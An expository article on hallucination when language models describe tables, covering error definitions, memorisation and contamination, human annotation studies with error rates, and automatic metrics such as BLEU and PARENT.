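# Hallucination when language models describe tables, and how the age of the data affects accuracy

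## Describing a table, and what a model may already know about it

Table-to-text generation produces sentences that describe a given table or draw conclusions from it. It is one branch of data-to-text generation, where the input may also be a weather record, a product sheet or a set of facts about a person. Researchers have worked on it for decades, and where errors have serious consequences many systems still fill in hand-made templates, as Onderková notes in *Thesis Proposal* (2026). Large language models can do the task from a plain instruction and write fluently, but they also produce statements that the table does not support, which are usually called hallucinations.

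In an early example from *ToTTo* (Parikh and Wang, 2021), a neural system summarised the Wikipedia fact box of Constant Vanden Stock, a Belgian footballer, and called him an American figure skater. Anyone who can see the box will notice that error at once, but a correct sentence can be harder to judge. Many of the tables in the standard tests come from Wikipedia and were online years before developers trained the models under test. If a model correctly writes that Belgium came third, it may have read this off the table, or it may have recalled the result from training and hardly used the table.

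### From cells to sentences

A language model works on text, so the table must first be converted into a string. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Logical Natural Language Generation from Open-Domain Tables*, used a template that lists the cells row by row and adds a few connecting words. (Their dataset, LogicNLG, has 7,392 Wikipedia tables with five sentences for each, and much later research builds on it.) Kasner and Dušek (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, pasted the data in as JSON, CSV or Markdown, common formats that presumably appear often in training data. The string goes into a prompt with an instruction, and the model writes its answer from left to right.

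So "the table" means everything in that string, which is often more than the grid. In ToTTo, Parikh and Wang's dataset, a model must summarize a few highlighted cells of a Wikipedia table in one sentence. Of 100 examples checked by hand, 82 needed the page title and 12 needed background information. Models also guess at what the string leaves out, as they did when Kasner and Dušek omitted the units. Guessing is usually harmless for temperatures, but wind speeds could just as easily be in km/h as in m/s.

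Take an invented table of cup winners, copied from a website in June 2023:

| Lowland Cup: club | Titles | Last title | Ground capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldermouth | 5 | 2019 | 21,000 |
| Brackwater | 4 | 2023 | 14,500 |
| Corrin Vale | 2 | 2011 | 9,000 |
| Dunmere | 0 | none | 6,500 |

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Table-to-Text Generation Capabilities of LLMs in Real-World Information Seeking Scenarios*, sort statements about tables into nine kinds, according to the operation behind them. The cup table has room for all nine, here in a rough order of difficulty:

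| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Simple (copies a cell) | Aldermouth has won five titles. |
| Comparative | Aldermouth has won three more titles than Corrin Vale. |
| Count | Three clubs have won the cup at least once. |
| Ordinal (ranks) | Brackwater has the second-highest number of titles. |
| Superlative | Aldermouth has the largest ground. |
| Aggregation | The four clubs have eleven titles between them. |
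| Negation | Dunmere has never won the cup. |
| All | Every ground holds more than 6,000 people. |
| Unique (distinct values) | No two clubs have the same number of titles. |

Zhao and colleagues used the list because, when the prompt didn't specify a kind of statement, GPT-3.5 kept writing numerical comparisons and left out everything else of interest. They therefore had annotators label the test sentences of LogicNLG by kind. In the resulting new dataset, LoTNLG, the prompt specifies the kind of statement to write.

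A model can copy a cell with one lookup, but it has to check a whole column to state a superlative, and a single exception makes a statement about all rows false. Word order adds another difficulty, which Chen and colleagues illustrate with a medal table. In a sentence saying that Colombia won 2 more silver medals than Canada, the number comes before the kind of medal and the second country, so a model that writes from left to right has to produce the "2" before it has written down what it is subtracting. Writing out the working first avoids this problem, and many experimenters now prompt for it.

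For statements with *all*, *some*, *no* and *most*, Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, set out exact truth conditions. Let R be the rows that the sentence is about and S the rows with the property in question:

- *all*: R ⊆ S (every row in R is also in S)
- *some*: R ∩ S ≠ ∅ (at least one row is in both)
- *no*: R ∩ S = ∅ (no row is in both)
- *most*: |R ∩ S| > ½|R| (more than half of the rows in R are in S)

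"Most clubs have won the cup" is correct, because three of the four have. "Most clubs have a ground for more than 10,000 people" is wrong even though it uses only information from the table, because two out of four is not more than half. Eida and colleagues found many such errors with Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model they tried. All its statements used only the table's columns and values, but just 48.7% of them were correct.

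### What counts as a hallucination

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) takes the standard split between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations from earlier work on summarisation and applies it across the field. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the input, while an extrinsic one adds something the input can neither confirm nor refute. The survey's example for tables is a basketball score sheet on which the Houston Rockets have 18 wins and 5 losses. Giving the record as 18–4 is an intrinsic hallucination. Adding that Houston has won six of its last seven games is an extrinsic one, because the sheet doesn't list the results of earlier games.

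Ji and colleagues count the remark about the last seven games as a hallucination, even though it might be true. They grant that a true addition can make a text more informative, but note that tolerance for such additions is very low in data-to-text work.

Researchers use the term "hallucination" more loosely than this suggests. In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025) reviewed 64 human evaluations of hallucination published between 2019 and 2024. Judges compared the text with the input far more often than with anything else. But seven papers used outside knowledge, eleven didn't make clear what the judges compared the text with, and five didn't define hallucination.

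Annotators need something they can apply to a phrase on the page. Kasner and Dušek settled on four labels, which an annotator attaches to the offending words. They illustrate them with a record for the Nokia 3310 phone, which lists the colours black, blue and grey and a display of 320x240 pixels:

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | contradicts the data | the phone has a 320x320 display |
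| Not checkable | the data cannot settle it | the phone comes from Finland |
| Misleading | gives a wrong impression in context | the phone is available in black |
| Other | bad grammar, repetition, irrelevance | a remark that the data seem incomplete |

"Incorrect" and "not checkable" are plainer names for intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. "Misleading" has no counterpart in that split. Onderková's example is "Alice has two cookies", said when Bob also has two. The sentence is true, but it seems to set Alice apart. *FreshTab* (Onderková, Plátek and colleagues, 2025) used the same four labels on table descriptions and pooled "incorrect" with "misleading" in part of its results, because some annotators had treated the two as interchangeable.

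Kasner and Dušek deliberately chose coarse labels. An older scheme separated wrong names, wrong numbers and wrong words, and they gave up that distinction to get clearer boundaries and better agreement between annotators. The labels have since been used in prompts for LLM judges, language models that look for errors in another model's output. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) has such a judge apply all four labels, with the explicit rule that omissions are not errors.

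### Comparing what the text and the data entail

In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, van Deemter (2024) argues that definitions of this sort group together cases that should be separate. His example is a record for a cheap Italian restaurant. Under the definition Dušek and Kasner proposed in 2020, a text contains a hallucination when it does not follow from the data, and an omission when the data do not follow from the text. "A veggie restaurant" and "an affordable Norwegian restaurant" therefore both count as hallucination plus omission, although only the Norwegian one contradicts the record. The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination separates those two, but it puts "a veggie restaurant" in the same category as "an affordable veggie Italian restaurant", which gives everything in the record correctly and adds one detail.

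Van Deemter's remedy is to check entailment in both directions. Does the text follow from the data? Do the data follow from the text? Where neither holds, do the data rule the text out? That gives five relations, and a weather record with a single number is enough to show them all:

| Relation of text to data | Record: cheap Italian restaurant | Record: above 22 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Well matched | an affordable Italian restaurant | above 22 |
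| Too weak | an Italian restaurant | above 21 |
| Too strong | an affordable veggie Italian restaurant | above 23 |
| Independent | a veggie restaurant | below 25 |
| Contradictory | an affordable Norwegian restaurant | below 22 |

(Two oddities fit in as special cases. "Italian or not" is too weak because it is true of any restaurant whatever, and "a veggie steak restaurant" is too strong because it contradicts itself.)

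Van Deemter acknowledges that the scheme applies in full only where the text is supposed to express all of the data. Nobody wants a sentence that repeats a whole table, so nearly every good table description is "too weak", which does no harm. Two parts of the scheme still apply to tables: the requirement that the text follow from the data, and the distinction between three ways of failing it, which are saying too much, saying something unrelated, and saying the opposite.

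"Follows from" is itself less crisp than it looks. If the record has the temperature above 22 °C, does it follow that the day is warm? A forecast of "wall-to-wall sunshine" is fine, though no record mentions walls. Onderková and Dušek, in *Checking for Implicit Assumptions in Data-to-text Generation*, ran into the problem with sentences that people had written. They translate statements from LogicNLG into a logic programming language and run them against the table. One statement has the racing driver Felice Bonetto in two different cars. The table lists a Maserati, an Alfa Romeo 159A and an Alfa Romeo 159M, so the statement holds if the two Alfas count as one car, and nothing in the table settles whether they do. Of 20 suspicious cases that Onderková and Dušek checked by hand, four turned on a missing assumption of this kind. (Ten were bad translations into logic, and six were errors in the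 human sentences.)

People also find the five relations hard to apply. Calò's doctoral thesis, *Automatically Expressing the Meaning of Logical Formulae in Natural Language* (June 2026), was the first to use a logic-based framework of this kind on real data, and the human annotators reached only low to modest accuracy. Any count of hallucinations therefore contains some noise.

### Supported by the table, true of the world

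Van Deemter explicitly leaves truth in the world out of the scheme, treating it as a separate question. A text is faithful if the table supports everything in it, and factually accurate if it is true of the world, whatever the table contains.

In the Lowland Cup example, suppose that Brackwater won again in 2024 and 2025, bringing it to six titles, and that everything else in the table still holds. Suppose also that railway workers founded Aldermouth and that Dunmere plays in red.

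| | True of the world | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the table | Corrin Vale last won the cup in 2011. | Aldermouth has won more titles than any other club. |
| Contradicts the table | Brackwater has won six titles. | Dunmere has won the cup once. |
| Goes beyond the table | Railway workers founded Aldermouth. | Dunmere plays in green. |

The sentence about Aldermouth's record matches the table, but it misinforms the reader because the table is outdated. The model could not fix this by reading more carefully; someone has to supply a newer table. The sentence about Brackwater's six titles is true, but an annotator who has only the table must mark it "incorrect". The detail about the railway workers is also true, and its label is "not checkable".

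A test of whether a model can read tables has to mark a true sentence as an error if the table doesn't support it. Otherwise the model gets credit for reading when it has only remembered. This standard may not suit a newspaper, and Onderková grants that people who want insights from data will often care about real-world accuracy as well as faithfulness.

People shift between asking whether a text follows from its input and asking whether it is true, often without noticing. Van Deemter describes a pilot study on advertisements in which annotators were to accept claims about an "amazing atmosphere" that nothing in the input supported, because a court would have trouble proving them false. Van Deemter concedes that this comes close to asking whether the text is true. Published "hallucination rates" for questions that a model answers without any source essentially measure whether the answer is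 true, since there is no input to be faithful to.

### What the model has met before

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Its parametric knowledge, or "memory" for short, is what it can recall from training without being shown it. The term comes from the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Contamination means that the training data contains test material or text that reveals the answers.

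Kasner and Dušek assume that any published test set may have ended up in training data. LoTNLG very probably did, since Onderková and colleagues state that its data was available when each model they tested was trained. Contamination can also come from other text, such as a newspaper report of a cup final that names the winner listed in the table.

One way to test a model on data it hasn't seen is to use a fresh table, meaning one whose contents did not exist before the model's cutoff. FreshTab, a method by Onderková and colleagues, searches Wikipedia for pages created after a chosen date and for pages about events that happened after it. A new page can still have old contents, and they found one that was a translation of an existing article in another language. Tables also stop being fresh as newer models appear. Their first English test set covers February to May 2025, which was new to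 the models of that spring but predates the cutoff of a model trained on data up to 2026. FreshTab now collects a new set every month. Another way is to make the data up, as Eida and colleagues did when they had GPT-5.5 write 100 tables about subjects such as patients, shops and farms.

How memory affects a description depends on how it stands to the table, and there are three conditions to keep apart.

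The information a model learned in training may match the table. In the medal table of the 2024 Summer Olympics, the United States and China each have 40 golds, but the United States leads in total medals, 126 to 91. If a model's training cutoff is after the Games, its training data probably includes those figures many times. The model could therefore describe the American lead correctly with or without the table, and a reader couldn't tell from the sentence whether it had used the table.

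A model's training data may contain nothing about the event a table describes. For example, a model with a cutoff before the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025 could get the number of missing people only from the table. In the FreshTab experiments, one model wrote that Myanmar had the second-highest number, equal to the total across all the affected countries. It had presumably treated the "total" row as a country. The model had no training data on the earthquake that could have corrected this mistake, but it had enough general knowledge to distinguish a total from a country.

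A model's memory may also conflict with the table. Experimenters can create this conflict with a counterfactual table, which replaces real facts with plausible false ones. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) did the same with short lists of facts instead of tables. One of their altered records put the Battle of White Mountain in 2013. They told the model to use only the data and to keep every value exactly, but Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, wrote 1620. Although that is the real year of the battle, it is a hallucination because it contradicts the data. The conflict can also arise outside experiments, when a fact changes after somebody saves the table. A model with a 2026 cutoff, given the Lowland Cup table from 2023, might well "correct" Brackwater's four titles to six.

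When a table conflicts with what a model remembers, researchers can tell which source the model used. Here, the 2013 could only have come from the table, and the 1620 only from memory. If the two sources had agreed, a correct sentence could have come from either.

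## How often human annotators find errors in table descriptions

The most direct way to count hallucinations is to have people compare a text with its data and mark every error. This is slow and expensive, and even careful annotators disagree. Researchers still need these counts to test whether an automatic method works.

### Basketball reports before large language models

In 2020, Craig Thomson and Ehud Reiter of the University of Aberdeen published a protocol for human annotators to find errors in table descriptions. They tried it on basketball reports of about 300 words that systems wrote from game statistics. *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text* (Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan, 2023) describes the procedure in detail.

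Three people check each report against a statistics website. All of them know basketball and have passed a test on a text with known errors. They highlight and categorize every error and, where they can, write down the correction. A curator then compares the three versions and keeps the errors that at least two people found. The process costs about $30 per report.

The error categories are wrong names, wrong numbers, wrong words, statements that mislead in context, statements that nobody can check, and a catch-all category for nonsense. A statement that misleads in context can be literally true. For example, one report on a Memphis win described Isaiah Thomas as "adding" 15 points. He did score 15, but for the other team.

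The protocol measures factual accuracy, not faithfulness to the data. Thomson and colleagues argue that a good summary includes inferences that are very likely but not certain. If the data lists a home game for Memphis without naming the venue, a system may write that the teams played in Memphis, and this counts as an error only if they played somewhere else. Annotators who know the sport also find this standard easier to apply, because they don't have to work out which facts the system had. The choice of standard affects how they treat information that isn't in the data, since true additions aren't counted as errors, but it makes no difference for wrong scores because the statistics are reliable.

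They applied the protocol to 30 reports from each of three neural systems, all older than today's large language models, and to 40 reports by human writers. The table gives average errors per report:

| Writer | Names | Numbers | Words | Context and other | Not checkable | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural system, 2017 | 6.5 | 10.3 | 6.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 24.3 |
| Neural system, 2019 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 4.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 18.8 |
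| Neural system, 2020 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 16.8 |
| Human writers | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 4.8 |

Even the best of the three systems made an error roughly every 18 words. Most of the progress between 2017 and 2020 came from fewer errors in numbers, while errors in names hardly decreased.

The human writers made more errors than the researchers had expected. Most of their 4.8 "errors" per report are statements that the annotators couldn't check, probably from writers who had watched the game or knew the teams' history. In the neural reports, such statements nearly always turned out to be false. Without the uncheckable statements, the human reports have 1.58 errors each. One writer wrote that a player was on court for 43 minutes instead of 34, and others seem to have copied a number from the next row or column. A fair target for a machine is therefore slightly above zero errors,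 although readers may forgive a person more easily than a program.

Counting errors also takes some judgement. If a report gives Lou Williams 30 points and six rebounds that were really Solomon Hill's, an annotator could count one wrong name or two wrong numbers. Annotators were supposed to choose the smaller count, but it isn't always easy to find. When one system wrote about a nonexistent "Dwyane Dragic", one annotator took this to mean Goran Dragić and another Lou Williams, and they corrected different parts of the sentence.

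Even so, the results are reliable. Each annotator working alone found 82% to 87% of the confirmed errors, and any two together found at least 95%. After four people reviewed the doubtful entries in the final list for the neural systems, about 98% of the whole list was judged correct. To test attention, the researchers had also planted 355 errors in the human reports, and at least two of the three annotators caught 94% of them.

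The same protocol works on a single table. In an example from ToTTo, a Wikipedia table lists the monthly production of three versions of an American tank destroyer. A neural system wrote that production of the M36 rose to 50 in October, 93 in November and 96 in December. The October and November figures belong to a different version, the M36B1, and factories made only 44 of those in December. The name, the December figure and the claim that production kept rising are therefore all wrong.

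### Four models on newly downloaded data

Kasner and Dušek collected new data for their study of large language models instead of using an existing test set. *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* describes Quintd, a tool that downloads records from public sources. The test set has 500 records, 100 from each of five domains: weather forecasts, phone specifications, ice hockey games, health statistics over time, and facts from Wikidata about people, countries, films and companies. Only the health statistics are tables in the narrow sense, with a column of dates and a column of values.

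They downloaded everything between November 2023 and January 2024, but not all of it was new. The forecasts date from 3 January 2024 and the hockey games from late November 2023, after all four models in the study had come out. The phones and the Wikidata entries are often much older, and one phone in the published examples went on sale in 2014. There was also no set of older records in the same domains, so the study cannot show whether models do worse on data they haven't seen. (Onderková and colleagues later made such a comparison, and their annotators found no more errors on the new tables than on the old ones.)

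Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr were open models with 7 billion parameters each, and the fourth model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5. All four received the same instructions to write a short paragraph and not to add anything they couldn't derive from the data.

Kasner and Dušek first tried the models on separate development data, then cleaned up the test records based on what they saw. They removed identifiers and other clutter, shortened the longest records, and added the missing units. The published error rates therefore exclude most of the errors that missing units can cause. The same models would presumably have done worse on raw tables from the web.

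They then hired 100 annotators through Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. Each annotator read 20 texts in a median time of 47 minutes, or a little over two minutes per text. The annotators judged the texts only against the data, using the four labels described earlier, and had instructions to leave words unmarked when they weren't sure.

| Model | Texts with an error | Errors per text | Errors per 100 tokens |
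|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 85.6% | 3.18 | 3.8 |
| Mistral | 81.2% | 3.85 | 3.4 |
| Zephyr | 75.6% | 2.58 | 2.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.6% | 1.39 | 1.6 |

(A token is a word or part of a word. The last column divides the number of errors by the average length of the texts.)

The domains differ a great deal. In the next table, each cell gives the range for the three open models and then the figure for GPT-3.5:

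| Domain | Texts with an error | Errors per text | Errors per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 90–92%; 75% | 5.7–10.0; 2.6 | 4.3–5.2; 2.3 |
| Ice hockey | 76–89%; 76% | 1.7–2.7; 1.4 | 2.0–4.2; 1.7 |
| Health statistics | 85–88%; 57% | 2.3–3.2; 1.1 | 2.9–3.8; 1.7 |
| Phones | 61–74%; 57% | 1.7–2.1; 1.4 | 1.2–2.0; 1.1 |
| Wikidata facts | 66–87%; 38% | 1.3–1.9; 0.5 | 2.6–4.9; 1.5 |

Weather is the hardest domain, probably because the model has to condense a long series of readings into a few sentences about whole days. A hockey record is short, but the model must work out who won. Kristall Saratov lost one game 1–5 at home, but Llama 2 wrote that it had won "with a final score of 1-5". Mistral wrote that Saratov won 1–0 and then, in the same paragraph, that it lost 3–1.

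The Wikidata records contain only a handful of facts, and the models added others. On average, these texts had 1.01 statements that could not be checked against the data and only 0.11 that contradicted it. The record for the company Driven Brands, for example, seems to have held little more than its industry and country, but Llama 2 added a founding year, a headquarters in Charlotte, North Carolina, and four brand names. The brand names are so specific that they very likely came from the model's training data.

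Phone descriptions have the fewest errors per 100 tokens for all four models. One possible explanation is that describing a phone means copying values one after another, with nothing to calculate. Another is that the models learned the specifications in training. Specifications of older phones are widely available online, and *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, which reuses these records, suggests that models have already learned much of what is in them. Either explanation fits the numbers. Telling them apart would require data on phones released after the models, in the same format.

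Kasner and Dušek concluded that the models made too many errors for practical use when given only an instruction. That was fair for models from 2023, but all of them have long been superseded, so their error rates should not be quoted for current systems.

### How far to trust the marks

Two annotators read the same 100 texts, and Kasner and Dušek measured their agreement using correlation, where 1 means that two sets of counts rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.36 for single words, 0.53 for the number of errors in a text, and 0.85 for the average number of errors in a domain.

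The last figure looks good partly because the domains differ so much. Any reader will find more errors in a long weather forecast than in two sentences about a company. The annotators agree much more on which domains are harder than on which words are wrong.

The study also used GPT-4 as a judge, giving it the data, the text and the four error labels. GPT-4 listed the errors and had to write a reason before naming each one, which seemed to make its marks more precise. Judging all 2,000 texts cost about $45, roughly a tenth as much as the human annotation. GPT-4's marks correlated with the human annotators' at 0.26 by word, 0.52 by text and 0.93 by domain, about as well as the annotators' marks correlated with each other. GPT-4 and the annotators each marked about 21% of all words, but only about 6% were marked by both.

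Two judges' error counts can correlate highly even when their error rates differ. If one person marks exactly twice as many errors as another in every text, the correlation is still 1. GPT-4 was considerably stricter than the human annotators. It found errors in 89% to 94% of the texts by open models, while people found them in 76% to 86%. The gap was much larger for GPT-3.5's phone descriptions, where GPT-4 found errors in 97% and people in 57%.

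Crowdworkers make plenty of mistakes, so it isn't obvious which of the two to believe. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, a later study of weather, phone and football texts, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) used crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test, then checked 108 of their annotations. They judged 49 (45%) correct. Another 17 identified a real problem but had the wrong label, 4 were partly correct, 31 were wrong, and the rest were undecidable.

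A wrong label has little effect on a rate such as "texts with at least one error". If marks with wrong labels count as useful, about two thirds of the marks were useful, which is better than 45% suggests but still leaves many false alarms. False alarms raise an error rate and missed errors lower it. Nobody knows which effect was larger in the 2024 study, where annotators had two minutes per text and most texts had only one reader. The basketball figures are much more reliable in this respect because three people who knew the sport read every report.

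Some labels are also harder to apply than others. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, three researchers marked errors in the same 240 texts. Their agreement on the total number of errors in a text, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For the "misleading" label alone it was 0.03, which suggests that even experts don't agree on when a true statement misleads.

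### Errors per text and errors per claim

"86% of texts contain an error" sounds like a catastrophe, and "one claim in ten is wrong" sounds like a system that needs some work. The two can describe nearly the same performance. If each claim is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, then a text with *n* claims contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.1 and ten claims, that is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Longer texts make it worse:

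| Chance that a claim is wrong | 1 claim | 5 claims | 10 claims | 20 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |

A model must get about 99% of its claims right for 90% of its ten-claim paragraphs to be free of errors. The error rate per text is what matters to a reader who will act on the whole paragraph, but it is a poor guide for comparing models that write at different lengths.

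The choice of error measure can change which model looks worst. In the 2024 study, Llama 2 had the highest share of texts with an error, while Mistral had the most errors per text. But Mistral also wrote the longest texts, and Llama 2 had the most errors per 100 tokens. Similarly, Llama 2 made almost four times as many errors per text on weather as on Wikidata facts, but its Wikidata texts were short and had slightly more errors relative to their length.

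Errors cluster in certain texts, so the average number of errors per text can't be reliably converted into the share of texts with errors. If errors fell on texts at random, an average of *m* per text would leave a share of about e⁻ᵐ with none. For GPT-3.5, with 1.39 errors per text, that would be 25% of texts, but the annotators found no errors in 39%. For Mistral, the formula gives 2%, but the actual figure was 19%. Some texts, mostly weather forecasts, are full of errors while others have none, and a model that misreads a column once will probably keep misreading it. Annotators who mark very little would produce the same pattern.

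To calculate an error rate per claim, someone has to decide what counts as one claim. This sentence about the invented cup from earlier could be one claim or three: "Aldermouth, who play at a 21,000-capacity ground, have won five titles, most recently in 2019." Studies in which the model writes one statement at a time avoid the problem. In one such study, Eida and colleagues found that 48.7% of Llama 3.1 8B's statements were correct. Because this is a rate per statement, it can't be compared with the 85.6% of Llama 2's paragraphs that contained an error.

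### Templates, trained networks and language models

*Differences in Semantic Errors Made by Different Types of Data-to-text Systems* (Huidrom, Belz and Lorandi, 2024) uses the number of facts in the input as the denominator. It compares 15 systems on WebNLG, a dataset in which each input is a list of one to seven facts about something, and the text should express all of them. Three systems used rules or templates, ten were neural networks trained for the task, and two were large language models without such training (GPT-3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2).

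Fifteen evaluators read 30 texts each, two from every system, and marked omissions, additions and repetitions. Omissions count as errors here, unlike in most table descriptions. Evaluators had no separate category for a wrong value, so if a text turned "youth club" into "youth team", they were to mark one omission and one addition.

| Errors per input fact | Rules and templates | Trained networks | Large language models |
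|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 0.137 | 0.224 | 0.195 |
| Additions | 0.182 | 0.206 | 0.305 |
| Repetitions | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.005 |

The language models hardly ever repeated themselves, but they added the most information. They made about one addition per text, since the average input had just over three facts. This fits Kasner and Dušek's Wikidata results, where models also padded short records.

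Individual systems varied a lot around the averages for the three groups. One trained network made only 25 errors in its 30 texts, fewer than any of the rule-based systems, and another made 86. GPT-3.5 made 39 and Llama 2 made 57. The column on the right covers only these two language models, with 30 texts from each, so its results can't be generalized to all language models. The high count for templates is a little suspicious, since a template has few chances to invent anything. It may reflect how strictly the evaluators treated wording that differed from the input.

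Huidrom and colleagues also compared familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The omission rate was 0.301 when the input contained a kind of fact missing from the WebNLG training set, against 0.144 for familiar kinds. The addition rate rose much less, from 0.199 to 0.246. These differences don't establish that models make more errors on data that is new to them, because "unseen" here refers to the examples used to train the networks, not to the web text used to train GPT-3.5 or Llama 2. WebNLG had also been public for years before those two models appeared. The unseen facts come partly from other subjects, such as films and scientists, which may be harder.

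### What published evaluations leave out

Readers can allow for weaknesses like these only if a study reports how its annotators worked, and many studies don't. Schmidtová and colleagues checked the 64 human evaluations of hallucination in their survey for ten pieces of information, including who the annotators were, what instructions they had and how well they agreed. Only eight evaluations included all ten. More than 60% didn't report how the researchers had checked the quality of the annotations, for instance with a trial run or a training session.

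The most serious gap is in annotator agreement, which 27 of the evaluations did not report. Among the others, 20 reported high agreement, 15 medium and two low. Two seems far too few, given how poorly annotators agree on single words in studies that publish the figures. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that researchers tend to leave out low agreement figures, perhaps because they fear that reviewers will reject the paper. They ask reviewers not to reject papers for this reason, since low agreement may mean that the task is hard rather than that the annotators were careless.

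Instructions often lacked detail, and only six evaluations gave annotators examples. One set of instructions assigned a score of 1 to gibberish and also to text with any error, "even if there is one stuff that is not correct", so a paragraph with one wrong date would get the same score as complete nonsense.

Only 12 of the 64 evaluations had annotators mark the words that were wrong. It was far more common to sort whole texts into categories or rate them on a scale, which usually yields a rate per text and no way of working out a rate per claim. (Almost half of the evaluations concerned summaries of documents. Nine were about data-to-text generation, so the survey describes habits across the field and not particularly those of people who work on tables.)

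Kasner and Dušek's 2024 study of newly downloaded data does well by these standards. They published their instructions, the annotators' pay, a picture of the interface and the agreement figures, some of which are low. Huidrom and colleagues also published their instructions and pay, and they screened their evaluators. But each evaluator read a different set of texts, so agreement between evaluators cannot be calculated.

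The share of hallucination papers that mention human evaluation is also falling. The number that mention it is still growing, but the total is growing faster, and by 2024 fewer than half mentioned it. That year, 40 hallucination papers used LLM judges, up from one in 2023.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a human-annotated error rate for table descriptions written by the frontier models of 2025 and 2026. The closest figures come from smaller or older models and cannot be used as estimates for the frontier models.

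*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* reports the errors that three researchers marked in texts by Qwen3, a family of open models from 2025, on 60 of the Quintd records. The 1.7-billion-parameter version, with no extra training, made between 1.1 and 3.9 errors per text, depending on the domain. The 32-billion-parameter version made between 0.4 and 1.3, though in four of the five domains it had first been trained on another data-to-text dataset. These counts aren't comparable with the higher ones for the 7-billion-parameter models of 2023. The researchers chose the 60 records so that every type of error would turn up, which makes the sample unrepresentative. Also, records that were new in January 2024 had been public for more than a year when Qwen3 came out.

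*A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (2026) is recent, but the models it tests are small or old. It compares GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which write from left to right, with LLaDA, a diffusion model that fills in the words of a text over several passes. Human annotators labelled 30 outputs from each model. LLaDA did best, with 47% of its outputs faithful to the table. GPT-2 went off topic in 40% of its outputs, which is very different from how current models fail. After extra training on the task, 27% of LLaDA's outputs were faithful, and 40% substituted one name for another. The drop in faithful outputs, from 14 to 8 out of 30, could be due to chance.

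GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, described all 500 Quintd test records for the comparison with Qwen3. An LLM judge, GPT-5.1, counted between 0.1 and 1.1 errors per text, depending on the domain. The human annotators didn't read any of GPT-4.1's texts.

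## Automatic checks of statements against tables

Human annotation is too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model, so many researchers also score texts automatically. The traditional method compares a model's text with a reference, a text that a person wrote for the same data. New tables don't have references yet, and Onderková and colleagues, who collect new tables every month for FreshTab, don't consider it feasible to have people write references at that pace. They need reference-free evaluation, which checks a text directly against the input.

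Researchers have not agreed on how to check statements against tables automatically. Huidrom, Lorandi and colleagues (2025) compared 29 automatic methods with human ratings of texts based on short lists of facts, and they still describe evaluation as a challenge. For tables, the methods range from counting shared words to translating a statement into a program and running it.

### Counting shared words

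BLEU, a metric from machine translation, measures how many of the word sequences in a text also occur in the reference. ROUGE is a similar metric from summarisation. Both treat the reference as the ideal text, which is a problem when it contains facts that aren't in the table.

Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, illustrate the problem with the Wikipedia fact box of Michael Dahlquist. The box lists his dates, his birthplace and his occupation (drummer), but not his band. The reference calls him a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm. Here are three possible outputs, all of which begin with his name and dates:

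| Output | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| a drummer | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| a drummer from Seattle, Washington | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

BLEU gives its highest score to the only false output, because that sentence has the same structure as the reference. The third output is the most informative and the fact box supports it, but ROUGE ranks it last. In WikiBio, the source of this example, 62% of the references, like this one, contain information that the box doesn't support.

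PARENT, the metric that Dhingra and colleagues propose, also gives credit for overlap with the table. Each word sequence in the output earns one point if it occurs in the reference. Otherwise it earns *w*, the share of its words that occur in the table. "From Seattle" isn't in the reference, but one of its two words is in the fact box, so it earns half a point. "Grateful Dead" earns nothing. In simplified form:

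precision = points earned ÷ number of word sequences in the output

Recall has two parts. One is the share of the reference that the output covers, with each word sequence weighted by *w*, so that a system loses nothing for leaving out "Silkworm". The other is the share of the table's entries that the output covers. PARENT multiplies them as follows, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much the table counts:

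recall = (coverage of the reference)^(1 − λ) × (coverage of the table)^λ

The final score combines precision and recall. (The full version averages over sequences of one to four words. For ToTTo, Parikh and Wang changed the recall part so that only the highlighted cells earn extra credit.)

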